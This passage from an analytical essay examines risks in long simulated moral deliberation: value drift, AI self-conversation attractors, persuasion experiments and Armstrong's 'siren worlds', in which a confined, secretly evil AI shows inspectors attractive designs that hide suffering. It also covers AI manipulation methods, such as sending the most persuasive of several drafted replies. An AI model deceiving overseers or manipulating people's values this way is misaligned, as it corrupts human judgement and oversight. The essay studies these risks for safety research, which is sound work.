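Ana's 37% chance of lasting a thousand years at a yearly risk of 0.1% assumes that nobody ever repairs the damage. To include repair, let c be the chance that an intact deliberator becomes corrupted during one stage of the process, and r the chance that a corrupted one recovers during a stage. If p(t) is the chance that she is intact after t stages, then

p(t+1) = (1 − c) × p(t) + r × (1 − p(t)).

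The first term covers the case where she was intact and stayed so, and the second the case where she was corrupted and recovered. In the long run p(t) settles at the level where losses and recoveries balance:

p* = r / (r + c).

With c at 0.1% and r at 1%, her long-run chance of being intact is 0.01/0.011, or about 91%. The chance settles near that level within a few hundred stages, so she is about as likely to be intact after 10,000 stages as after 1,000. Without repair, her chance after 10,000 stages would be less than one in 20,000.

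The long-run figure depends only on the ratio of the recovery rate, r, to the corruption rate. If recovery is as likely as corruption, the figure is 50%. If r rises to 10%, it is 99%. On these assumptions, a designer gains far more by making Ana better at catching her own mistakes than by cutting her deliberation from a thousand years to five hundred.

But the formula gives every kind of corruption the same chance of repair, and Armstrong's argument gives reason to doubt this. If Ana has dropped a value, or has stopped checking conclusions she likes, she has also lost her motive to correct the change. Suppose one corruption in ten is permanent, and she recovers from the other nine at the old rate of 1% per stage. The table shows her chance of being uncorrupted at the end under each assumption.

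| Stages | No repair | All corruption repairable | One corruption in ten permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% | 84% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 91% | 37% |

In the last column, the length of the deliberation matters again, but the same damage takes about ten times as long because permanent corruption occurs at a tenth of the rate. A designer therefore learns less from Ana's general ability to correct herself than from the share of corruptions that destroy that ability.

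The model also optimistically treats a repaired deliberator as fully recovered. If Ana spends 80 years under the influence of a bad idea and then rejects it, she may still hold many conclusions she based on it. The model's rates are invented too, but experiments on group discussion offer some indirect evidence about how people's views shift and whether they shift back.

### What a few days of discussion does to people

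Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 Colorado citizens to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Talking mainly made people more extreme. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives more conservative.

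Sunstein gives two causes for this pattern, known as group polarization. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments raised favour the side the group already leans toward, so a member who weighs them all fairly will still move that way. People also compare themselves with the other members and adjust their views to fit in. The first cause can operate without vanity or bad faith, and it applies fully to a group of Ana's copies, who share the same blind spots.

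In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues studied America in One Room, a meeting designed to prevent both effects. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States gathered in Dallas for a long weekend. The event was a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues under controlled conditions and then answers the same questions again. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questionnaires without joining the discussions.

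The organisers assigned participants at random to groups of about 13, so most groups contained both Republicans and Democrats. People with opposing views checked the briefing papers for balance. Trained moderators made sure each group covered the arguments on both sides, and panels of competing experts answered the groups' questions. Participants gave their opinions in confidential questionnaires, so nobody had to declare a final position in front of the others.

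The questionnaire covered 47 policy proposals. On 26 of them the parties were sharply divided beforehand, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 10. After the weekend the parties were closer together on 22 of the 26, and the researchers counted 19 of these shifts as significant. The control group hardly moved. Some changes were very large. Democratic support for a plan to give every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%, and Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%.

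The contrast with Colorado suggests that which way a group drifts depends heavily on who is in it and how the discussion works. But a few groups can't show which pattern is typical. *Deliberative Distortions?* points out that any one group may or may not polarize on any one issue, whatever the quality of its discussion, so researchers need to look at the spread of results across many groups, issues and settings.

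The Dallas results also don't establish that the participants' values improved. The researchers measured the distance between the parties, and two parties can converge on an error. On the refugee question, Democrats moved further from the middle, with opposition to admitting fewer people rising from 58% to 75%. The gap still narrowed because Republicans moved a long way toward the Democrats.

The changes in policy views mostly didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, averaged each participant's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 before the weekend to 3.17 just after it, but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, it went from 4.26 to 4.79 and then to 4.34. In comparison with the control group, the long-term effect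 on policy views seemed to vanish. A year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and in how they voted.

The reversion is encouraging if the main fear is that a short period of intense discussion will permanently distort people. The participants went home to their usual friends and news and an election campaign, and most of the change wore off. But these surroundings undo good changes as readily as bad ones, so someone who learned the equivalent of Ana's lesson about crabs that weekend might have lost it too. A deliberator in a sealed simulation doesn't return to an old life, so whatever pulls ordinary people back toward their earlier views may be missing.

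### Language models left to talk

Researchers can make language models talk for much longer than volunteers will, and can repeat a conversation hundreds of times, but a model is only loosely comparable to a person. During an ordinary conversation, the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same, and only the text it responds to gets longer. A simulated person would keep forming memories and habits. So experiments on models can show how small reactions add up to a result that nobody planned, but researchers can't use them to estimate how fast Ana's values would drift.

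The best-known case is in Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic connected two instances of the model and told them, for example, that they had complete freedom. In at least 90% of the conversations, the two instances soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space to represent silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

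Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and called the result a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the conversations recalls that essentially all of them followed the same path. The model even reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, which gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

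Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares these conversations to an image generator copying a picture, then copying the copy, and so on. Such chains usually end in the same kind of caricature, whatever the first picture was. A slight bias could build up in the conversations in the same way, with each instance answering its partner's warmth with slightly more. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions this explanation and a related experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025), in which repeatedly paraphrasing text led to a stable alternation between two versions.

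Ana and her copies would form a chain of this sort if they spent centuries answering one another. A leaning too weak for anyone to notice in a single conversation could determine where they ended up, though they might lose interest and stop first. When the Claude instances could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, and they didn't reach the bliss state.

Anthropic also showed transcripts to the model and asked for its opinion. Its replies expressed wonder, and it concluded that such conversations should continue. This is close to the self-referring test that worried Armstrong. The model approved of the conversations even though it had not taken part in them, perhaps because it had the same tendencies as the instances that did.

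Conversations between later models centre on different topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of similar tests from Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72% of conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity, roughly whether the speakers were putting on an act, in about 46%. Conversations between instances of Mythos Preview, the newest model tested, most often centred on uncertainty. Training evidently affects where the conversations go, but according to *Section 7*, a companion page, 55% of the Mythos Preview conversations still ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself.

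Ko and Geiping looked for such end states in a more orderly setting. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either another instance of the same model or a different model. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then compared where the debates ended. When a model debated another instance of itself, the replies started in a region shared by all the models and moved to one characteristic of that model. When two different models debated, each tended to move toward the other's region, but some moved more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, for instance toward its tendency to comment on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

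Their measure of how separate the regions are is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's end points, and they treat any score above one as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance includes the spread of both sets of end points, so the score is bound to exceed one, and two sets with the same centre and spread would score two. All but one of the eight models scored between 1.5 and 2.4. Better evidence is that repeated runs returned to similar regions and that debates without assigned sides separated in the same way.

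For a process with several deliberators, unequal influence matters more than the exact boundaries. If people influence one another as unequally as these models did, a group's conclusion could depend heavily on whichever member is hardest to sway, whether or not that member is right.

### Do models keep the values they start with?

Topics and style are only a rough guide to values. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) measured values more directly. The first prompt told a model to express either strong benevolence or its opposite, and later prompts did not repeat the instruction. The model then answered 100 questions from a values questionnaire in random order. The researchers repeated each run 50 times. The effect of either instruction faded toward neutral as the conversation went on, slightly faster for the instruction against benevolence.

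*Model vs. User* (2026) found a similar decline even when nobody had steered the model. The model expressed its favoured values strongly at the start of conversations, then settled at a milder level closer to the user's. Some attempts to steer a model against its leanings worked briefly at the start, but their effect had largely worn off well before the end.

An instruction in a prompt is added to a character that the model acquired in training, and when the instruction's influence fades, the model may be returning to that character. Ana's concern for animals is part of her character, so these results don't imply that it would fade in the same way. The results are more relevant to whatever the designers tell her on the first day. If they ask her to keep the interests of animals in mind, the request may have little effect on her after a few years unless someone repeats it.

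A model's trained character isn't completely stable either. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who identified a direction in models' internal activity along which the models move away from their usual assistant character during long conversations. This happened especially in conversations with vulnerable users and in those where the model reflected on itself. Deliberators in a specified deliberation process would also have to reflect on themselves a great deal.

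Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift can level off. They studied how far three models strayed from a user's goal over short conversations, taking a stronger model, GPT-4.1, as their standard. At each turn they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to possible next words, using KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. They describe the change from turn to turn as

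D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − δ,

where D is the divergence, g is the model's own tendency to drift away or return, and δ is the effect of a reminder about the goal. If g pulls the model back when it has strayed far, D settles around a fixed level, much as p(t) does when Ana has a steady chance of recovery. Divergence did stay within a fairly narrow band, and reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered it. For the smallest LLaMA model, the estimated resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

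Dongre and colleagues measured whether a model keeps track of its task, which they explicitly distinguish from drift in values. Their evidence that a force pulls the models back is also weaker than their evidence that reminders work. They infer the force because high divergence tends to be followed by a fall, but in a short, noisy series this will often happen by chance. The reminders are more useful to a designer, although in some cases drift resumed afterwards. They worked because someone outside the conversation had kept a fixed record of the goal. Ana could write such a record on her first day, but it would help only if she kept caring about what she had written.

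None of these models was trying to decide what to value. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, where they asked whether a model would change its preferences if it examined them. On a long task, it is useful to step back and reconsider the plan whenever doing so would change it. They tested models for this skill by starting them on quadratic equations with a method that couldn't solve them and recording when the models switched to one that could. But an agent that is good at stepping back may also reconsider its highest aims, and any aim that wouldn't survive this will last only until the agent reconsiders it.

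In these preliminary tests, larger and more capable models did more of this stepping back and had less stable preferences. The preference test covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, so it is weak evidence about current models and weaker evidence about people. The argument doesn't depend on the models, though, and it complicates the calculation of how well Ana can repair bad changes. She repairs them by re-examining her beliefs, and each time she does, she might also lose a value she should have kept.

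## Can a persuasive argument take over the deliberators?

Ana lost her concern for animals through centuries of drift. A persuasive enough argument might remove that concern in an afternoon and also convince her that she never needs to think about the matter again.

Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, wrote a memo about this danger in January 2024. He imagined that people have a superintelligent AI that does what they want and are about to spread to other stars. He agreed that they should keep reflecting on their values before making permanent decisions about the future, but he thought there was a substantial chance that the reflection itself would end in catastrophe. People have to consider many unfamiliar values to find the best ones, and some of these may take them over.

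### Traps and the duty to listen

Neyman's definitions refer to a hypothetical perfect process of reflection, one in which an outside observer would agree that nothing went wrong. For a particular person, a value system is:

- good if it is at least half as good as the one the person would reach through the perfect process;
- bad if it is at most 1% as good as that one;
- viral if merely considering it gives the person more than a 50% chance of adopting it permanently;
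- a trap if it is both viral and bad.

Many value systems are neither good nor bad by these definitions. The definitions also depend on the person, so a trap for Ana might not affect her neighbour, but it would trap every fresh copy of Ana. Neyman uses "considering" a value system to mean thinking about it closely enough to risk coming to hold it.

Neyman expects good value systems to be somewhat more contagious than bad ones, because it is generally easier to convince people of true things than false ones. He doubts this tendency is strong enough to make most viral value systems good, and he suspects it might even reverse among the most contagious ones. He thinks the most contagious ideas in history have an okay but not great record.

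That record supports only part of the argument. Cults and totalitarian movements have spread terrible values, but members leave, and whole countries have abandoned ideologies they once enforced. It is hard to name one that permanently converted most of the people who considered it. Still, as Neyman points out, an idea can do great damage without converting that many people. If each of a series of bad value systems has only a 5% chance of converting Ana for good, she is more likely than not to adopt one by the time she has considered fourteen.

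Ana could protect herself by refusing to consider any new values, but then she would gain little from her thousand years. Neyman thinks that people who want to explore properly need something like a duty to listen, which would require them to consider any proposed value system that might be much better than theirs. The same duty would oblige them to consider traps. They also can't avoid every viral value system, since the best ones are probably viral too. They would have to tell the good viral ones from the bad without considering either.

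Some invented numbers show how serious the conflict could be. Suppose that 1% of the value systems Ana meets at random are good and 3% are traps, and that any trap she meets catches her. The other 96% make no difference, so her chance of meeting a good one first is

1 / (1 + 3) = 25%.

Now give her a filter that removes 90% of the traps but also, by mistake, half of the good systems. Out of every 1,000 systems that come up, 5 good ones and 3 traps now reach her, and her chance becomes

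5 / (5 + 3) = 62.5%, or about 63%.

The filter helps a great deal even though it discards half of the good systems, but it slows the search. Without it, she finds a good system or a trap about once in every 25 systems, and with it about once in every 125. To give her a 90% chance of finding a good system before a trap, a filter that still discards half of the good systems would have to stop about 98% of the traps.

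Neyman calls a person "informed" once they have considered a good value system, whether or not they adopt it. Ana still has to recognise what she has found and stop listening, because her risk continues as long as she listens. Over the next 100 value systems that come up, her chance of meeting a trap is about 26% with the filter and 95% without it.

Neyman sketches some remedies, such as having an AI scan arguments before people consider them. One commenter thought traps are distinguished more by being irreversible than by being bad, since people who can still change their minds may recover from bad values. Another suggested that people need only listen to value systems that endorse listening to others, and would develop an "allergy" to any that forbade it. The same commenter expected subtler traps to get past this rule. For instance, a value system might include open-mindedness but always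 rank some urgent task above it, so that Ana never hears the other side.

### What a search for convincing arguments finds

The numbers above are based on the assumption that Ana meets value systems at random. With a very fast computer, she would more likely search for the ones with the most convincing arguments. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong described what such a search might find.

Armstrong imagined a secretly evil superintelligent AI that its designers have confined. They ask it for designs of future worlds, inspect them and bring about any world they approve of. The safeguards force the AI to do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to present. It would present what he called a siren world, which inspectors find irresistible but which hides terrible suffering in parts too complex for them to examine.

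Armstrong described a siren world that he thought would fool him. At first it would look complicated and frightening, with a hint of something deeper. As he explored it, he would seem to learn what he really valued, including things he had never put into words. Whenever he had a doubt, he would soon find an answer that confirmed how well the AI understood him. Successful moral reflection might feel much like this.

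If siren worlds are possible, an exhaustive search will find them even if there is no evil AI and nobody intends any harm, just as it would find the futures that Ana wildly overrates. Armstrong took the idea partly from Christiano's 2012 design, in which the modelled person could run such a search.

Armstrong argued that if a search ranks worlds by how good they seem, the top places will go to "marketing worlds", in which everything serves to impress the inspectors. This would be true even if genuinely good worlds outnumbered siren worlds, as one might expect because hiding suffering takes extra machinery. He compared two superintelligences, one with a population of independent, happy people and the other with puppets that it can make display any feeling. The puppets will score higher on whatever test of happiness the inspectors choose, because people who are really happy don't spend all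 their time proving it.

Arguments can be ranked in the same misleading way. Let C be how convincing Ana finds an argument, and split it into two parts:

C = S + P.

S is how sound the argument is, and P is everything else that sways her, such as style, flattery or the choice of examples. If S and P vary independently and both follow a bell curve, then the share of a highly convincing argument's lead over the average one that comes from soundness is, on average,

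var(S) / (var(S) + var(P)),

where var stands for variance, a measure of how widely something varies. If S and P vary equally, soundness accounts for half of the lead. If P has three times the spread of S, its variance is nine times as large, and soundness accounts for only a tenth. Ana does find sounder arguments by searching harder, but she also finds arguments that are better at swaying her for other reasons. A more careful reasoner, for whom P varies less, would gain more from the same search.

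Armstrong suggested searching less hard, for instance by taking the first acceptable world instead of the most attractive one. He also suggested limiting the options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to only about 33 million possible futures, which is probably too few to include a siren or marketing world, as long as none of the decisions creates an AI that tries to impress the inspectors.

One critic objected that lowering the standard for attractiveness doesn't make a world any better in other respects. Another pointed out that a small sample should, on average, contain the same proportion of acceptable worlds as a large one. Armstrong replied that what matters is whether the sample contains a siren world at all. If one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, a random sample of 10^110 worlds would contain about ten billion acceptable ones and almost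 certainly none of the dangerous ones. His reply depends on dangerous worlds being far rarer than acceptable ones, and nobody knows how to estimate how common either kind is.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a modest search for convincing arguments. Language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. For part of the study, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and used the one the trained model predicted would be most persuasive.

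With open-source models, this selection added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the trained model was selecting only for persuasiveness. Training the chatbots instead to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but hardly changed persuasion. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point to the persuasive effect, so tailoring contributed little to these chatbots' success.

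A prompt that told the models to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy. It made them 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. But only 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate under this prompt, compared with 78% under the others.

The chatbots' inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of packing in claims than a cause of their persuasiveness. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, and across the whole study, false claims added no persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A siren world depends on deception, whereas these chatbots became less accurate because the selection was for something other than accuracy, as the split between S and P would suggest.

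### Is attack easier than defence?

Ana is in more danger if someone wants her to reach a particular conclusion. In 2018 Wei Dai argued that it would be easier for an AI to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the intended values or started to act in the attacker's interest, and AI systems learn well from clear measures like this. A defender has no such measure, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information or discussion. People could protect themselves by cutting off all contact with others, but this would badly damage their moral development.

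Dai also thought simple values give an attacker an advantage. An AI serving someone with simple values has a precise definition of what to spread and protect. An AI serving someone with complex values and moral doubts has to leave that person free to change, which makes them harder to protect.

Christiano agreed that manipulating values is much easier than deliberating well, but he was more hopeful about defence. He and Dai later discussed a future in which AI assistants read people's messages first and warn them about the intended effects. Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one with the best predicted effect, a defender with an equally capable AI can make the same prediction. The assistant can explain the error when a message contains a false claim or invites a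 false inference, and can help the person stick to a policy on threats when it contains a threat.

He supported this with an argument about evidence. Let X be the judgement Ana would reach after ideal deliberation. Her AI observes only X′, the judgement she actually reaches, and uses it to form X″, its best guess at X. An attacker sends her a message to push X′, hoping to move X″ as well. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, it can predict the push and allow for it.

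Suppose an essay lowers the weight Ana gives to animals by about 20 points, whether or not its conclusion is true. If her rating falls from 70 to 50 after she reads it, the drop gives the AI almost no evidence about X, so the AI's own estimate stays near 70 and the attacker hasn't changed what it will do.

Christiano acknowledged that real cases are more complicated, partly because nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation. The argument also requires the AI to treat Ana's judgement as evidence, which an AI built on his 2012 formula would not do.

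Dai was thinking of a subtler attack. The attacker's AI would imitate a normal human conversation about philosophy or what people ought to do, perhaps over a very long period, while steering it toward a chosen conclusion. The conversation may well rely on a false philosophical claim that neither the target nor the target's AI can recognise as false. They would need to have solved metaphilosophy, the study of what makes philosophical reasoning reliable, to detect the falsehood.

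Christiano worked through a simple version of this attack, in which the attacker drafts several replies a person might naturally give and always sends the one that most favours the chosen conclusion. Suppose that each natural reply pushes Ana's view a random amount in either direction, with an average of zero and a standard deviation, or typical size, of one unit. After 100 such replies, she will probably be within about 10 units of where she began. If the attacker sends the best of twelve each time, the average push is about 1.6 units, and after 100 replies she will have moved about 160 units towards the attacker's conclusion, even though an honest friend might have said any one of them.

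A capable defender would notice after a while that the errors keep pushing in the same direction. Christiano thought it could then judge that further replies of this kind would be harmful. But he saw a possible gap in this defence. Honest replies will also lean toward a conclusion if it is right, and the defender never sees the drafts that the attacker rejected, so it may not be able to tell whether the conversation leans further than it should.

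He thought this could happen only when the answer depends on things that other people know but Ana and her AI don't, or when they have some other reason to defer to a process involving others. A group of deliberators that divides up the work would regularly meet both conditions. If Ana spends a century on animal minds while a colleague studies population ethics, each has to trust the other's conclusions without being able to fully check them.

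Experiments on persuasion have so far tested an easier case, in which the misleading claims are about facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers' fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. A version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The sizes of these effects were not statistically different. Ordinary GPT-4o produced similar results. With both versions, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy more highly than those against it and said they had learned more from them.

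The truth did have some advantages. In the study with the unrestricted model, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the researchers instructed ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the case for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, while the case against them remained about as effective as before. Sometimes the chatbot presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But true statements can also mislead people when important context is left out. Conversations promoting the conspiracy theories still raised belief when nearly everything the chatbot claimed was accurate.

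Corrections worked well, as Christiano's reply would predict. After the misleading conversations, another instance of the same model rebutted the false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The defender undid the attack despite being no more capable than the attacker, but it had an important advantage: the researchers knew which chatbot had misled people and told the participants. The correction also came immediately, before anyone had drawn further conclusions from the false claims. An attack like the one Dai described might leave no factual errors to rebut, and Ana might not know that anyone had misled her.

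### How strong is the attacker?

AI systems have already been more persuasive than some of the best human persuaders in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

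Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Forty-three of the debaters then received eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results significantly.

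The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

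A deliberator in Ana's position could remove much of this advantage by taking a month over every paragraph and having her computer check each factual claim. The experiments provide less evidence about how she would cope with claims that nobody knows how to check, which is where Dai expected the most trouble.

### Changed opinions and changed values

A person's opinion about a policy depends on their values and on what they think the policy will do. A false statistic can reverse the opinion without changing their values, and a correction can then restore it. A trap changes the values, including those Ana would use to decide whether a correction was worth hearing. Most of the experiments measure opinions or factual beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence about traps.

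They also show that the effects of a single conversation usually fade. However, an early paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), found that talking to GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect remained two months later. The original abstract gave the number of believers as 2,190, but the study's data record, which has included correction files since September 2026, lists 2,044 in the main analyses.

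On political issues, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. In another of their experiments, an AI increased donations to a charity by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. Four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

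None of these arguments comes close to meeting Neyman's definition of viral, which requires permanent adoption. But the conversations lasted minutes, and the participants then returned to their ordinary lives. The researchers also chose persuasion methods for their immediate effects. An attacker who wanted a permanent change could choose arguments with lasting effects and keep talking to Ana for years. The experiments don't show how the effects of many conversations would add up.

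Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer to studying values. They asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above the midpoint and for a stricter view if they had rated it below.

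The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where the chatbot argued for strictness, and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 where it argued for leniency. The changes had not faded two weeks later, when the averages were 4.7 and 6.8. Ratings of the other scenarios stayed about the same. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers take this as a sign that people didn't notice the pressure, but someone can notice pressure from a chatbot and still like it.

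There are reasons to doubt that these people's values changed. The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. The comparison scenarios started at an average of 5.6, so they would show little of this effect. The researchers say that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Even so, someone might judge the manager less harshly after thinking of an excuse for him, while caring about fairness as much as before. Participants' views on how severely to punish wrongdoers changed much less consistently than their ratings of immorality. A stronger test would be to correct factual errors and supply missing context, then check whether the new ratings persisted.

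An argument might corrupt the result without changing Ana's values. The AI acts on her final message, and writing that message is an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, in which AI systems tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second experiment, a conversation with the AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

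The methods that changed people's attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was one of the best of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the worst for getting people to sign it. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The researchers compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a modest link between changing attitudes and gaining signatures.

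Signing a petition takes far less thought than deciding what a powerful AI should do. But people often fail to act on values they hold, and an argument can affect whether they act on them. Suppose Ana still cares about animals in her last year, but a companion convinces her she needn't mention them because any sensible AI will look after them. The designers could examine her values on the final day and find them unchanged, but the AI would still receive a goal that gives animals no weight.

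## How could the designer, or the AI that uses the answer, steer the process?

To talk Ana out of mentioning animals, the companion has to be in the house with her and win an argument. A designer can get the same final message without arguing with her or telling her anything false, because he decides who deliberates, on what question, with what help and for how long.

### What the designer decides

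Suppose the designer still wants a future full of cheap meat, but has promised never to lie or to remove a book. He can start by choosing who deliberates. If ten honest and able veterinarians volunteer, he can pick one who has spent her career on cattle farms and thinks of animals mainly as stock.

Even if the designer has to take Ana, he still writes the opening question. If he asks how people can live as well as possible, she may work for centuries without any reason to think about crabs. The examples he attaches to the question can also affect her answer. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) mentions two formally alike cases: pulling a lever that sends a train into one person, and pushing someone in front of the train. People tend to react differently to them, so someone who builds a theory from the first case may reach a different theory than someone who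 starts from the second. The paper lists the choice of examples among the ways an AI could steer the people it learns values from, along with choosing whom to ask and asking people when they are tired. A designer could use any of these methods.

The order of the reading list can bias Ana even if the library is complete. If she starts with forty years of reading on hunger and food prices, she will already hold a theory when she reaches the science of animal pain, and will see that science as a complication. Her tools can also bias her. If her computer can forecast harvests to the tonne but can't model a nervous system, she will have exact figures on one side of the question and guesses on the other.

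The designer also sets the stopping rule. If he can foresee how Ana's concern for animals will fade, he can get the answer he wants by choosing when the deliberation stops.

With several deliberators, he chooses how to combine their views. Suppose 100 people finish with these rankings:

- 40 prefer no protection for animals, then protection for mammals only, then protection for all animals;
- 35 prefer protection for all animals, then for mammals only, then none;
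- 25 prefer protection for mammals only, then for all animals, then none.

Three ordinary voting rules give three different winners.

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | No protection, with 40 |
| Drop the option with the fewest first choices, then vote between the other two | All animals, by 60 to 40 |
| Compare every pair of options | Mammals only, by 60 to 40 over none and 65 to 35 over all animals |

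*What if everybody argued at the same time?*, a newsletter post by mattdpearce, quotes the political theorists Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg as saying, in a response to a Google DeepMind study, that different procedures can produce very different collective choices from the same inputs. The procedure may also be hard to see. According to *habermas machine*, a post on LessWrong, DeepMind's AI mediator for groups, the Habermas Machine, uses two language models to draft statements of the group's position and narrow them down to one through a simulated election. The participants see the winning statement, so a lot depends on how the designers set up the election.

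### A simulated public

In March 2023 the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed a process in which all of these choices are visible. *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) starts from questions such as what a chatbot should say about abortion. A representative group of citizens could deliberate on a few of these, but each group costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and there are millions of questions. So Leike would record some real deliberations and train a language model to imitate the participants. Each participant would write a page or two about their upbringing, politics and firm moral views, and the model would learn to argue as a person with that background would. Copies of the model with different backgrounds could then debate a new question within minutes. Leike estimated that a dollar would buy tens of hours of simulated discussion.

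He didn't mean this to replace human decisions on important matters. A user who objected to a chatbot's answer might press a button to start a simulated debate about it, then read the transcript. If the simulated public disagreed with the chatbot, the case could go to human reviewers.

An AI would write the briefings, as neutrally as possible, and another could act as facilitator. Leike asks how to help participants who know nothing about a subject get started without steering them onto a path that affects their final decision. He has no answer, and the order of Ana's reading list raises the same difficulty. He also discusses whether participants should reach a result by debating until they find a compromise, by holding a ranked vote, or by quadratic voting, which gives more influence to minorities who care strongly. He calls this choice very important and lists it among the proposal's drawbacks.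 Another drawback is that the few people who record the original deliberations influence the outcome far more than anyone else.

The main protection against steering is openness. Anyone could read the debates, change the participants or the voting rule, and see whether the result changed. This would expose a result that depends on one unusual setting, but it wouldn't show which setting was right. Easy reruns also help a dishonest designer, who can try hundreds of settings in private and publish the one whose result he likes.

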